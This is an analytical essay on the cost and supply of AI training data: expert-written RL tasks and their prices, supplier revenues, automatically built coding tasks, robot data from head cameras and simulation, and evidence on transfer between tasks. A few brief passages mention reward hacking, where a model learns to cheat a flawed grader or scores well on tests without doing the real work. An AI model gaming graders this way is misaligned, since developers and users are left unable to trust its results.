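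The estimate below uses the mathematicians' rates for a routine office task and the bankers' rate for a valuation. It assumes that engineers cost $100 an hour and that the supplier rejects one task in four. The hours are also assumptions, except for the ten hours for the banker's rubric.

| | Routine office task | Company valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the task, answer and rubric | 4 hours × $50 = $200 | 10 hours × $150 = $1,500 |
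| Blind solve | 1 hour × $50 = $50 | 4 hours × $150 = $600 |
| Review | 1 hour × $25 = $25 | 2 hours × $150 = $300 |
| Engineering and checks for cheating | 1 hour × $100 = $100 | 3 hours × $100 = $300 |
| Share of a $20,000 software copy | $100 | $100 |
| Cost of each attempted task | $475 | $2,800 |
| Cost of each accepted task | $633 | $3,733 |
| Price after the supplier's margin | $950 | $5,600 |

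The last row assumes that a third of the price is the supplier's gross margin. Mercor's margin was 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Information.

The routine task falls in the middle of the usual price range, but the valuation costs nearly three times the top of that range. A supplier that charged $2,000 for a valuation would have to pay its experts less, find faster ones or skip some of the checks. A developer with its own team could avoid the supplier's margin and get the valuation for about $3,700, which helps explain why OpenAI is building such a team.

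Suppliers can also refuse to pay experts for rejected work. On the mathematicians' platform, a contributor earns nothing for a question that the model quickly gets right, even if he spent an hour trying to write a hard one. This keeps out easy questions but also encourages strange ones. An accountant on the same terms would earn more from a question about an obscure exemption that the model gets wrong than from one about the kind of return she prepares every day. A developer trying to cover ordinary work needs both kinds of question.

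### Mechanize's argument for expensive tasks

In August 2025, when most tasks were probably cheaper than this, the founders of Mechanize argued that developers should pay more. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, started from the cost of the computing that a developer uses to train on each task. They assumed that the model would write 500,000 tokens per attempt, make 64 attempts, and cost $15 per million tokens, the price that xAI then charged customers for the output of its Grok 4 model. One training run on one task would therefore cost

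500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 = $480.

Developers use the same task in several experiments and training runs. With five uses, the total is

$480 × 5 = $2,400.

The figure of half a million tokens was a forecast for the following year. In Mechanize's experience, the most advanced training tasks at the time took about 100,000 tokens per attempt, which gives $96 per run and $480 over five uses. Erdil and colleagues concluded that spending much less than $500 on a task was already inefficient, and that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task.

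Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it benefits if developers accept this argument. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with the argument's direction but thought it overstated spending on the average environment perhaps tenfold or more. He put the computing cost of a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. He said that many tasks are shorter than the ones Mechanize had in mind, and that AI companies can easily charge customers three times what the computing costs them. He also expected developers to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on computing for reinforcement learning, because they can increase computing purchases much faster.

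The lowest prices that Barber and Denain found a few months later fit Greenblatt's estimate, and the highest come close to Mechanize's.

The computing cost is a reason to avoid broken tasks, but not a reason to spend an equal amount on data. Suppose 30 per cent of a supplier's cheap tasks are faulty, and the developer uses each task five times without noticing, at a total computing cost of $2,400 per task. The average waste is 0.3 × $2,400 = $720 per task, so checks that removed every fault would be worth up to $720 more per task. If the developer notices the faults after one run, the waste falls to $144. If the computing costs only $100 per task in total, as it could on Greenblatt's figures, the waste is at most $30. A bad grader can also teach the model to cheat, which would justify paying somewhat more than these amounts.

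### Why quality control limits growth

Developers could presumably offer enough money to attract more experts. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, says the company has more than five million experts in its network. But one founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy compared with managing them and checking their work. Another said that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality was limiting his company's revenue.

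Data production is hard to scale partly because only someone who could have written a good task can reliably judge one. A supplier that doubles its output also needs twice as much reviewing, and senior bankers who review other people's valuations have less time to write their own. The new reviewers also have to agree on a standard. If one rejects any valuation with an unusual growth rate and another accepts any with a plausible explanation, the developer gets inconsistent data even if both reviewers are competent.

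Mercor's contractors produce more work than its staff can check. The company pays contractors more than $4 million a day and has around 400 full-time staff, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. If the contractors average $100 an hour, they work 40,000 hours a day, or 100 hours for every employee. Contractors or software must therefore do most of the checking.

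Contractors may also use AI models to do the work. One researcher told Barber and Denain that preventing this was one of the main difficulties of managing contractors. If a banker asks a chatbot to build the valuation and submits the result, the developer pays $150 an hour for work a model could already do, and may train on the chatbot's mistakes.

Suppliers nevertheless use AI to check the experts' work. Snorkel AI, a data company, has experts design the scenarios, tasks and rubrics, and automates much of the checking, according to Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. Automated checking should work well for finding missing files and broken formulas. It is less reliable when the checking model can't yet do what the task is meant to teach. For example, a model that can't value a bank correctly could approve a rubric that uses the wrong method.

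### How much developers spend in total

Nobody publishes reliable totals for spending on training data. *Feeding the machine* gives rough estimates from investors and industry insiders of more than $10 billion in 2025. In 2026, DePue put spending across all suppliers at about $7 billion a year, excluding AI companies' internal work. Spending probably didn't fall while the suppliers were growing so fast, so either the estimates cover different things or at least one of them is wrong.

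The suppliers' own revenues offer a partial check, though the figures come from different dates and mostly from press reports.

| Supplier | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion a year, at the rate it reached by July 2026 |
| Scale AI | $2 billion expected for 2025 |
| Surge AI | More than $1 billion in 2024 |
| Snorkel AI | More than $350 million a year, at the rate it reached by September 2026 |
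| Handshake AI | More than $150 million a year, at the rate it reached in November 2025 |
| micro1 | $100 million a year, at the rate it reached by July 2025 |

These revenues add up to about $5.6 billion, which makes DePue's figure plausible. The total is inexact, since Scale also sells applications and works for governments. Sources disagree about Scale's 2024 revenue, which *Feeding the machine* puts at $870 million and Kourabi and Patel put at more than $1.4 billion. A yearly rate based on one month can also overstate how much a fast-growing company has taken in. Mercor's $2 billion is its June revenue multiplied by 12, but the company took in only $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to the summary of The Information's report. AI model developers supplied 91 per cent of that first-half revenue.

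DePue forecasts that spending on data will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. Spending would have to grow about 14-fold from $7 billion in 2026, nearly doubling every year. Some suppliers are growing much faster. Snorkel's annualized revenue rose from roughly $20 million to more than $350 million in 12 months. But part of the suppliers' growth came from customers leaving a rival. Several AI companies left Scale after Meta bought 49 per cent of it in June 2025, and demand for Handshake's services tripled overnight.

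Suppliers are also borrowing to expand. In October 2026 micro1 said it would spend $1 billion over 12 months on companies' operational data, with capital from Citi and Hercules (Constantin, 2026, *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*). It uses the data to build environments. It offers more than $100,000 for an ordinary partnership and more than $1 million for highly unusual data. At those prices, $1 billion would pay for at most 10,000 ordinary partnerships or 1,000 partnerships for highly unusual data.

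DePue bases his forecast on the idea that data and computing matter equally, so developers should come to spend similar amounts on them. They are still far from that. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than DePue's yearly total for all data suppliers. A year earlier, The Information reported that Anthropic was discussing spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

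Data and computing can both be essential without developers spending the same amount on each. A developer should buy more data as long as the next dollar spent on it improves the model more than a dollar spent on computing. DePue may be right that data will become the better purchase as developers run out of new data from the public internet. But reaching $100 billion would also require suppliers to find, train and check many times more people without letting quality fall, and the founders who spoke to Barber and Denain were already struggling to do that.

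### Tasks that models generate

Software is the exception, because programmers have already written much of what a task needs. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) used this in SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks that they assembled automatically. Kourabi and Patel, who expect AI companies to use similar methods, describe how it works:

1. A program collects 450,000 changes that programmers proposed to 30,000 public projects. It keeps those that solved a clearly described problem and that added or altered a test.
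2. A language model reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing it.
3. A program installs the project and runs the tests before and after the programmer's change. It keeps the task only if at least one test fails beforehand, every failing test passes afterwards, and nothing that worked before breaks.

This left 21,336 tasks, or about 5 per cent of the original changes. Commissioning that many at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost between $4 million and $43 million. Nobody had to write the tasks individually, but only because programmers had already described the problems, fixed them and written the tests for their own reasons.

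SWE-smith, another 2025 project, makes tasks by creating faults in the same code. A language model adds subtle errors to working programs or undoes past repairs, and simpler software makes mechanical changes such as deleting a loop. A fault becomes a task if it breaks at least one existing test. This method can produce far more tasks from each codebase, but the faults may be less like the ones programmers make. Kourabi and Patel think the leading AI companies probably combine both methods to build their coding environments.

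Developers train on tasks of this kind. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, the main public site for sharing code. The automatic checks show that the tests can distinguish the broken program from the repaired one, but not whether a repair is well designed. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the same tests while some are much better engineered. Erdil and colleagues, who sell handmade tasks, say that automatically generated ones are generally less varied and give weaker training signals.

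Office work rarely comes with such tests. A developer could imitate SWE-smith by taking a sound financial model, having a program break one of its formulas and asking an AI model to repair it, using the original workbook as the answer. The AI model would learn to find errors but would not practice choosing a growth rate for an unfamiliar company. The developer still needs a person to decide which such choices are reasonable.

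Some companies are trying to automate this step too. The LLM Data Company has models look up information in reliable sources and turn it into rubrics. Kourabi and Patel see promise in the idea, but wrote in January 2026 that AI companies were still mainly buying rubrics written by people. Alex Ratner, Snorkel's chief executive, told Reuters in September that all the data useful to AI developers would need some human input for the foreseeable future, and some automation as well. His company sells that combination, but Project Mercury suggests why he could be right about the human part. Even if a model can produce another hundred workbooks in an afternoon, a banker may still need several hours to judge each one.

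## Tasks for which no data exists

Experts paid to write training examples mostly produce work that can be saved in a file, but much other work leaves no usable file. Sometimes nobody can put the skill into words, or people kept the result but not the steps that led to it. In other cases, the outcome comes years later, the work is physical, or the developer wants a model to do better than any person has. Developers could start recording some of this work now, but for the rest there is nothing to record yet.

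### Skill that people can't put into words

In *Is AI the new breadwinner?*, Serôdio distinguishes knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been from knowledge that can't be. In one of his examples, TSMC or Intel copies a manufacturing process to a new factory, with the same machines and written procedures, but the share of chips that work can at first be tens of percentage points lower than at the old one. Engineers at the old factory have learned to recognise, for instance, a pattern of defects across a silicon wafer that points to contamination, and the new team has to learn this for itself.

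Serôdio cites the economist David Autor's explanation that such work is hard to automate because programmers can't specify what they can't observe. This is a serious problem for someone writing rules, but a model trained on examples needs only what the engineer saw and concluded. Serôdio accepts that statistical systems can sometimes learn to interpret heart murmurs this way.

A chipmaker could start collecting this data now by saving each defect map with the engineer's diagnosis and the cause the team eventually confirmed. If a factory solves 20 such problems a month, collecting 1,000 cases would take about four years. Several people often contribute to a diagnosis, so the chipmaker would need to save their conversations too.

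Whisky blending is hard to record fully. A master blender tastes and smells 50 or more cask samples to keep a brand consistent. Laboratories can measure the chemicals in each cask, but no simple formula connects them to flavour. A distillery could save the blender's choices alongside those measurements, and a model might learn something from them, but the data would lack part of what the blender tasted and smelled.

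### Steps that nobody kept

A bank can't recover the steps behind its finished valuations, so somebody has to record analysts building new ones. This could start at once. Forethought's figure of 300 years of experience from 1,000 people in four months is right, and even slightly low:

1,000 × 4 months = 4,000 months ≈ 333 years.

At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 670,000 hours. If each analyst builds one valuation a week, the developer gets roughly 17,000 valuations.

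Recording 1,000 people for four months yields 333 years of work, but it misses much of what one person would see in 333 years. A recording of American tax accountants from May to August would miss the rush before the April deadline. It would not show any project longer than four months from start to finish, or how a decision turned out a year later. Recording 333 people for a full year would yield the same number of hours and include every season.

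The plan also needs 1,000 people who do the job. If there are fewer, recording the same 333 years takes longer, even if everyone agrees to take part.

| Group | People | Time to record 333 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of Fortune 500 companies | 500 | 8 months |
| Heads of government of UN member states | 193 | 1.7 years |
| Monks who know the full recipe for Chartreuse | 2 | 167 years |

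Serôdio also cites the Carthusian monks, who make the liqueur Chartreuse from 130 plants. After 1903, a firm tried to copy it by chemical analysis and failed.

For skills specific to one role, Forethought expects an AI system to "shadow" the person who has them, as an apprentice would. These roles are not visible in labour statistics, which group the only person who schedules maintenance at a particular factory with thousands of other planners. Recording her work for four months yields only four months of experience, which is very little for current training methods.

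### Decisions with slow or rare results

Suppose a company decides to build a factory abroad and won't know for five years whether that was wise. It could record the meetings now, but a developer couldn't score them until then. The company also makes the decision only once, so there is no second attempt to compare it with.

Luck makes the result harder to interpret. A strategist who makes the right choice 60 per cent of the time would need about 200 decisions to show with reasonable confidence that she does better than a coin toss, which would take two centuries at one big decision a year. Five hundred companies could supply enough decisions in one year, and the outcomes would be known five years later, so a first scored collection would take about six years. It would still mix very different industries, and it might show that strategists as a group have some skill without showing which of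 their habits helped.

Crises are also rare. If a certain kind of emergency strikes a firm once in 50 years, 1,000 firms that agreed to keep records would together see about 20 a year. They could record their training exercises sooner, but the person who writes an exercise also decides which response counts as a success. Business simulations have the same weakness. A computer can simulate five years of a factory's sales in a second, but the results depend on what the programmer assumed about customers and competitors.

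### Recording physical work

The largest gap is in data on physical work. There are roughly 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, but according to Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot*, robotics has no public equivalent.

The established way to make robot data is *teleoperation*. A person steers a robot through a task, such as pouring water from a jug, while a computer saves the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. The developer then trains a model to predict the operator's next movement from those images and positions. The method's great advantage is that the robot can make every movement in the data. But each operator needs a robot and often can't feel what it is touching, and much of the data is useless.

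Chen reports in *Take Ten-Thousand* that the hardware could cost hundreds of thousands of yuan per set and that operators often had fatigue and joint pain. China had 40 state-owned centres for collecting robot data by the end of 2025. Yet the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks has only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*.

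Cameras worn by people are cheaper because they don't require a robot. In May 2026 the start-up Shift offered to clean any New York apartment for free because it planned to sell robotics companies the recordings from cameras its cleaners wore under the brims of their caps. A Chinese clothing factory paid its sewing workers an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear head cameras (易 2026, *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*). The start-up Memories.ai pays gig workers to film physical work and says that three leading AI laboratories are among its customers (Shao 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*).

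Video doesn't record how hard a hand is gripping or which commands would make a robot do the same thing. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a collection of first-person video covering 56 types of task, is therefore meant to be used with robot data. Some companies have people wear gloves or exoskeletons, which capture more about each movement and make the wearer move more like a robot.

### Turning video into robot skill

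Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, describe how NVIDIA gets from one to the other:

1. Software estimates the position of 21 points on each hand in 20,854 hours of head-camera video. It converts these into wrist movements and the joint angles of a robot hand, and a model learns to predict them.
2. The model then trains on people and robots doing similar tasks at matching tables, with the same arrangement of cameras. This takes about 50 hours of human data and only 4 hours of robot data.
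3. Finally, it trains on up to 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each task it will be tested on.

The five test tasks included unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. Pre-training on human video raised average task completion by more than 55 per cent compared with training from scratch.

NVIDIA's GR00T 2, presented in November 2026, used far more video. NVIDIA tested it on 50 tasks that the robot hadn't practised, chosen from those on which the model succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time after five demonstrations, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026). On these 50 tasks, it succeeded 40 per cent of the time with no demonstrations, 71 per cent with one per task and 95 per cent with five. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes in total. The model doesn't process touch and sometimes misses small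 errors, such as a half-turned screw.

A separate test provides better evidence of the human video's effect. When NVIDIA went from training on none of the video to training on all of it, a real robot's success rate across 72 tasks rose from 50 to 70 per cent (iXBT's *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей*, 2026). The robot also carried out four laboratory procedures that the model had learned from recordings of people, without any teleoperated examples.

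### The size of the shortfall

NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours of human motion recordings from an internal collection of a million hours, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026). The Chinese retailer JD.com has announced a much bigger effort.

| Collection | Hours |
|---|---|
| Largest open collection of robots performing tasks | 3,500 |
| Teleoperated robots, used for GR00T 2 | 23,500 |
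| Head-camera video, used for GR00T 2 | 402,730 |
| NVIDIA's internal collection of human recordings | 1,000,000 |
| JD.com's target for two years, from April 2026 | 10,000,000 |

JD.com plans to involve up to 600,000 people, an average of about 17 hours each. At the 670,000 hours per job in Forethought's example, JD.com's target would cover 15 jobs. If 300 of the 923 occupations in the American database are mainly physical, recording them all that thoroughly would take about 200 million hours, or 40 years at JD.com's planned rate. Other companies are also collecting footage, including Figure, a humanoid robot maker, which says people have uploaded 37.5 million videos to its app. But collectors have to discard unusable footage.

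O'Shei writes that gathering as much data by teleoperation would take decades, but the time depends on the number of robots. A million hours is 500 years of work for one robot and five years for a hundred.

The shortfall looks enormous when compared with text. A large language model might train on 10 trillion tokens, which would take 5 billion hours to listen to at 2,000 words an hour, the rate Patel assumed for a child. That is about 12,000 times the hours of head-camera video used for GR00T 2. But an hour of video of somebody assembling a pump may be either more or less useful for training a robot than an hour of speech is for training a language model.

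The trend in robot performance is a more useful guide. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, average task completion was 0.30 after pre-training on 1,000 hours of video, where 1 would mean finishing every task. NVIDIA says this more than doubled with 20,000 hours. If the score rose to 0.60, each tenfold increase in video added about 0.23. If that trend continued, the score would approach 1 at about a million hours of video, an amount NVIDIA already has. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) found a similar trend with up to 50,000 hours, though it measured success in simulation.

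This makes a shortage of data look much less serious for work like the five test tasks, all of which a robot with a fixed base could do. It is weak evidence about work like plumbing, where a plumber may have to reach behind a boiler. Each further gain also needs more data than the last, and repeated footage of the same factory job may not provide it.

### What simulation has supplied

Simulation has largely solved the data problem for walking. The robotics company Figure had a copy of its robot attempt to walk millions of times in a physics simulator, which gave it years of practice in a few hours. The resulting model worked on the real robot. Another company, Skild, trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and the model could control a four-legged robot even after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half.

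Handling objects is harder to learn in simulation, because a virtual robot that moves at random may never hit a nail with a hammer, which leaves reinforcement learning no success to build on. In a 2017 experiment with this task, rewarding the model only for finishing didn't work. With extra points for steps such as picking up the hammer, it took 50 hours to learn and used an awkward grip. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned a better technique in about six hours, so simulation still depended on some human data.

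The grip was awkward partly because the simulator didn't model friction accurately. When developers can't measure a property like this, they often vary it in the simulation. OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube with the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated practice, and kept widening the range of simulated conditions so that real conditions would fall within it. The Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of practice in 94,200 virtual settings. Its model could then put a real apple on a real plate, but the researchers said that handling cloth and liquids and fitting a peg into a hole were open problems, as Understanding AI reports.

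Simulation may be moving those limits. Writing for NVIDIA in *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026) says it is now helping researchers teach robots to align gears and connect cables. NVIDIA sells the simulators and the chips, so independent tests on unfamiliar parts would be more convincing.

Robots could collect their own data while doing useful work. The company Physical Intelligence is trying this at a chocolate factory. But robots need a fair amount of data before anyone will use them, and a robot that repeats one job all day records much the same data each time.

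### Work better than any person has done

If no person has done the work well enough, there is nothing to record. A developer then needs a grader that can recognise better work. In Go, the rules determine who won, so DeepMind's systems could surpass the best players by playing against themselves. Douglas told Patel that reinforcement learning can teach language models new knowledge in the same way, if the scores are reliable enough.

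The time this takes depends mostly on how long grading takes. A computer scores a game of Go almost instantly, whereas a new treatment for Alzheimer's disease needs experiments and then trials in patients. Douglas expected progress in biology to be limited partly by how fast cells grow. Forethought suggests that a model could spend a long time thinking about a problem and then train on its improved answer. That works only if longer thinking produces better answers, and somebody would still have to test a new medicine.

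### The Goodhart Singularity argument

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that AI companies could automate their own research and then, without leaving the data centre, quickly build a system that outperforms people at everything. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. He expects such a system to improve much more at tests than at real work. If he is right, developers will have to get much of their data by putting models to work in real businesses.

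He assumes that skill requires practice. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but are still far from able to practise law. He also cites Mechanize's account of its work, in which an engineer spends a week building an environment to fix one failure in a leading model. He argues that if practice at one task carried over to most others, AI companies would have shown it by now.

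The best reply is that practice at related tasks can be enough. GR00T 2 completed 40 of its 50 unfamiliar tasks at least once without a demonstration of any of them. However, the selection of tasks makes that result look better than it is, and five demonstrations still made a large difference. Reed's premise therefore holds in the weaker form that a model needs practice at something similar. Experiments are needed to determine how similar it has to be.

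Reed's next premise is that the data for practice mostly doesn't exist. For most tasks, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is an exception because the text online is the work itself. If the internet had never existed, he guesses, teaching models to program would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other tasks are in that position now. A learning method that needs less data can't help with tasks that have none.

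A developer could make the recordings itself. Reed writes that Anthropic could build factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors, but he thinks this would be slow and very expensive. Companies are already making such recordings more cheaply by putting cameras on people in existing workplaces. JD.com's 10 million hours would still be at most a thousandth of what Reed guesses is needed. GR00T 2 learned a good deal from far less, which suggests that his guess is much too high for simple manual tasks. It could be more accurate for negotiation or management, where video shows little of what matters.

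Reed also argues that simulation can't supply the missing data, because nobody inside a data centre can judge success at work they don't yet understand. He reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that automatic graders had accepted on one benchmark. For commercial work, he adds an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek that purchases depend on preferences nobody knows until customers act, so no simulator can contain those preferences.

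A simulation can teach a model something useful without being accurate, provided that the developer varies it widely and checks the results in the real world. This works for walking robots, and the results are easy to check because the robot either falls over or stays up. Checking a simulation of a new restaurant is much harder, since the owner may have to run the restaurant for a year to find out whether people will come.

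Human managers can't know what customers will want either, so a model would only need to guess about as well as a manager to replace her. Reed could therefore be right that a data centre can't produce a superhuman chief executive on its own, and developers could still find enough data to automate much of the work that managers do now.

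## How far training on one task helps with others

How much data developers would need to collect, and so what it would cost, depends heavily on transfer between tasks. Counting every combination of software, state, taxpayer and industry turned one tax task into 55,000, but a model that could learn these things separately would need material on only 87 subjects. Transfer could shrink the whole list of tasks in the same way. If the data for each task also taught a model to do ten others, developers could cover the 11,768 office tasks in the MIT study with about 1,070 datasets. If the data for each task taught only that task, they would need 11,768 datasets, plus material on the local variations.

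Training on other tasks can help a model learn a task even when that task still needs its own training data. For example, if practice on other tasks raises a model's pass rate on payroll from 0.2 to 2 per cent, the model is still too unreliable to run a payroll. But its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 12 to 73 per cent, which is enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

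### Near and far transfer

*Near transfer* is improvement on new problems in a familiar setting, such as another client's accounts in the same accounting software. *Far transfer* is improvement in a different occupation, such as when training on bookkeeping makes a model better at drafting contracts. Many cases fall in between, such as bookkeeping in different software.

To measure transfer, a developer keeps some tasks out of training and tests the model on them before and after. If the omitted tasks are a random sample of the bookkeeping exercises, the test measures near transfer. To measure far transfer, the developer has to leave out a whole occupation, including its software and documents. Training a second copy of the model on the omitted occupation also helps, because it shows whether direct training would have added 6 points or 60 where transfer added 5.

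Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, saying that much of the published evidence that reinforcement learning generalises comes from tests on tasks close to the training tasks.

### Moving to a new environment

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models in five simple environments: an online shop, a search tool, a simulated household, a crafting game based on Minecraft and a grid world. Training on some tasks in an environment helped a lot with other tasks in the same environment. When they trained the larger model only on the easier shopping tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5 out of 100.

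In ten runs, each training one of two models in one of five environments, scores rose by an average of about 46 points in the training environment but only 3.4 points in the other four. The effect on the other environments varied widely. Training with the search tool raised the larger model's shopping score from 29 to 47, while training in the grid world cut it to 10.

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found that training a model in one environment usually made it worse in others. They trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one environment each, and success rates in other environments fell in 16 of the 18 comparisons. For example, after training in an online shop, one version's success rate on household tasks dropped from 25.8 to 10.8 per cent.

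Both studies used the same shop and household environments, so their results can be compared, although their training methods differed. Training on shopping tasks raised household scores by 9.9 points for the smaller Qwen model, but lowered them by 2.4 points for the larger one and by 15.0 and 4.9 points for the two versions of Llama. A developer therefore can't expect the effect measured in one model to hold for every model.

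Liu and colleagues also found that more realistic training environments do not always preserve other skills better. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, harmed other skills less than training in the more realistic household environment. They think environments preserve other skills better when the model has to read more at each step and plan further ahead. To test the effect of reading more, they added irrelevant details to the training text, such as the colour of a wall. One version trained on shopping scored 25.8 per cent on household tasks with these details and 17.0 per cent without them. The higher score was also above its score before any shopping training. They consider their evidence on environments suggestive because they had only four to compare.

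A developer would normally train a model in many environments. When Xi and colleagues trained models in several environments one after another, the models learned the new ones and lost little of what they had learned in the earlier ones. Loss of skill is therefore more of a problem for tasks that nobody thought to include in the training.

### From mathematics to office work

Mathematics problems are cheap and easy to grade, so developers would save a lot of money if training on them also improved performance in very different subjects. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 openly available models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects used for training and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

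Those models differed in much more than their training subjects. Hu and colleagues therefore trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems. One copy was trained on mathematics, another on programming, and the third on a range of other subjects. Training on mathematics also improved programming. But neither mathematics nor programming training improved the model's answers on a group of tests covering law, finance and medicine.

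This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to teach a model office work by training it on mathematics. It is weaker evidence about transfer between office tasks, because the third copy got worse even at its own kind of question and so had no improvement to pass on. Most of the test questions were also self-contained, without the files and software of an office. But on one test closer to office work, a model that its developers had trained on finance fell from 64 to 48 per cent. The test involved checking statements against tables, a skill accountants need.

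People who make training data have noticed the same limit. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but carry over less well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. A researcher wanted the tasks in a collection to share common skills, so that training on one would help with others. Suppliers' testimony is useful because they see what developers order, but they may have an interest in promoting other kinds of task that they sell.

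### Practice in a simulated business

The best results for office work come from a supplier, Surge AI. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a support desk that Surge simulated for a fictional seller of computer parts. It has more than 2,500 records, including orders, products and warranty policies, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. Surge trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 support tasks with rubrics written by experts.

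| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 150 new tasks at the same support desk | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| Customer service in a different retail simulation | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, 108 long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

Toolathlon includes tasks very different from customer support, such as marking coursework and managing servers. The model's gain on Toolathlon was about 60 per cent of its gain on new support tasks, compared with 7 per cent in Xi and colleagues' experiments. The difference could be because the model was much larger than theirs or because its training environment was more varied.

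The model probably learned better working habits. Many models that Surge tested at the support desk accepted the first ten search results as complete when there were obviously more, or used the first suitable tool without looking for a better one. On Toolathlon, the trained model took an average of 33 turns per task, up from 28, which Surge attributes to more thorough checking. Thorough checking is useful in almost any office software, but it doesn't give a model professional knowledge, such as a state's depreciation rules. The trained model still failed about three-quarters of the Toolathlon tasks.

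Surge sells environments like this one and credits the results partly to their realism. But it tested only one model and didn't train a second copy in a simpler environment for comparison, so realism may have contributed little. *AgentMercury* (2026) reports a similar benefit from business environments that an AI system generated. A small Qwen model trained in them improved in seven of eight areas of business work, although nobody had designed the environments around that test.

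### Variety and volume

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, trained versions of four small models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 kinds of problem, such as sorting numbers or solving Sudoku, and kept the rest of the training the same. They then tested the models on 50 other kinds. Every model did better with each increase in variety. A program can generate unlimited new problems of one kind, so a shortage of problems can't explain why the models trained on one kind did worst.

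Another small model had almost stopped improving from training on its original collection of 136,000 problems. Training it on 400 kinds of problem raised its average score on six reasoning tests by 3.37 points. Continuing with the original collection added only 0.49 points, even with more than three times as much computing.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a similar effect in programming. Training on 20,000 artificial problems of four kinds improved mathematics scores more than training on 25,000 real problems from programming contests.

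He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to put a number on the value of variety. They trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and separately increased the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task. They fitted each set of results with the formula

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞.

L is the negative logarithm of the success rate, so it falls as the model improves. D is the quantity they increased, K is a constant, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large D became. The larger α is, the faster the model improves as D increases. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the values they found for one model on mathematics and programming, and apply to the part of the loss above L∞.

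| What increases | α | Loss removed by doubling it | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 5 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 14 times |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% | About 550 times |

He and colleagues mostly tested 32-fold increases, so the last figure shows that repeated attempts help little, but it is a poor guide to the effect of 550 times as many attempts. They found the same order in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and task type they tried. Where they could separate the two effects, adding new apps, websites or software projects helped more than changing the tools within an existing one.

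With few environments, extra tasks added almost nothing. If this also holds for accounting, a developer with 1,000 tax exercises from one simulated firm would gain more from building a second firm than from writing another 1,000 exercises for the first. The experiments don't show how many firms would be enough. Most of the tests also covered only the type of work used in training, so they can't show whether training on varied tax work helps with contracts.

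The gains from variety can also be small. In *ToolVerse* (2026), training on 422 environments instead of 100 raised the score on an outside test of tool use only from 35.0 to 37.5 per cent. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with several *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools, worked much better than training with one, but adding more didn't always help.

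Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as variety. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) points out that researchers usually compare the wording of tasks or their fields, but these comparisons may reveal little about the abilities a model learns. For example, two simulated shops can sell different goods but train the same skills.

### Amodei's argument from pre-training

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive why AI companies were building so many training environments if their models would soon learn new work on the job. Amodei answered that the goal was to give the model enough varied practice to handle tasks it had never practised, "not to teach the model every possible skill".

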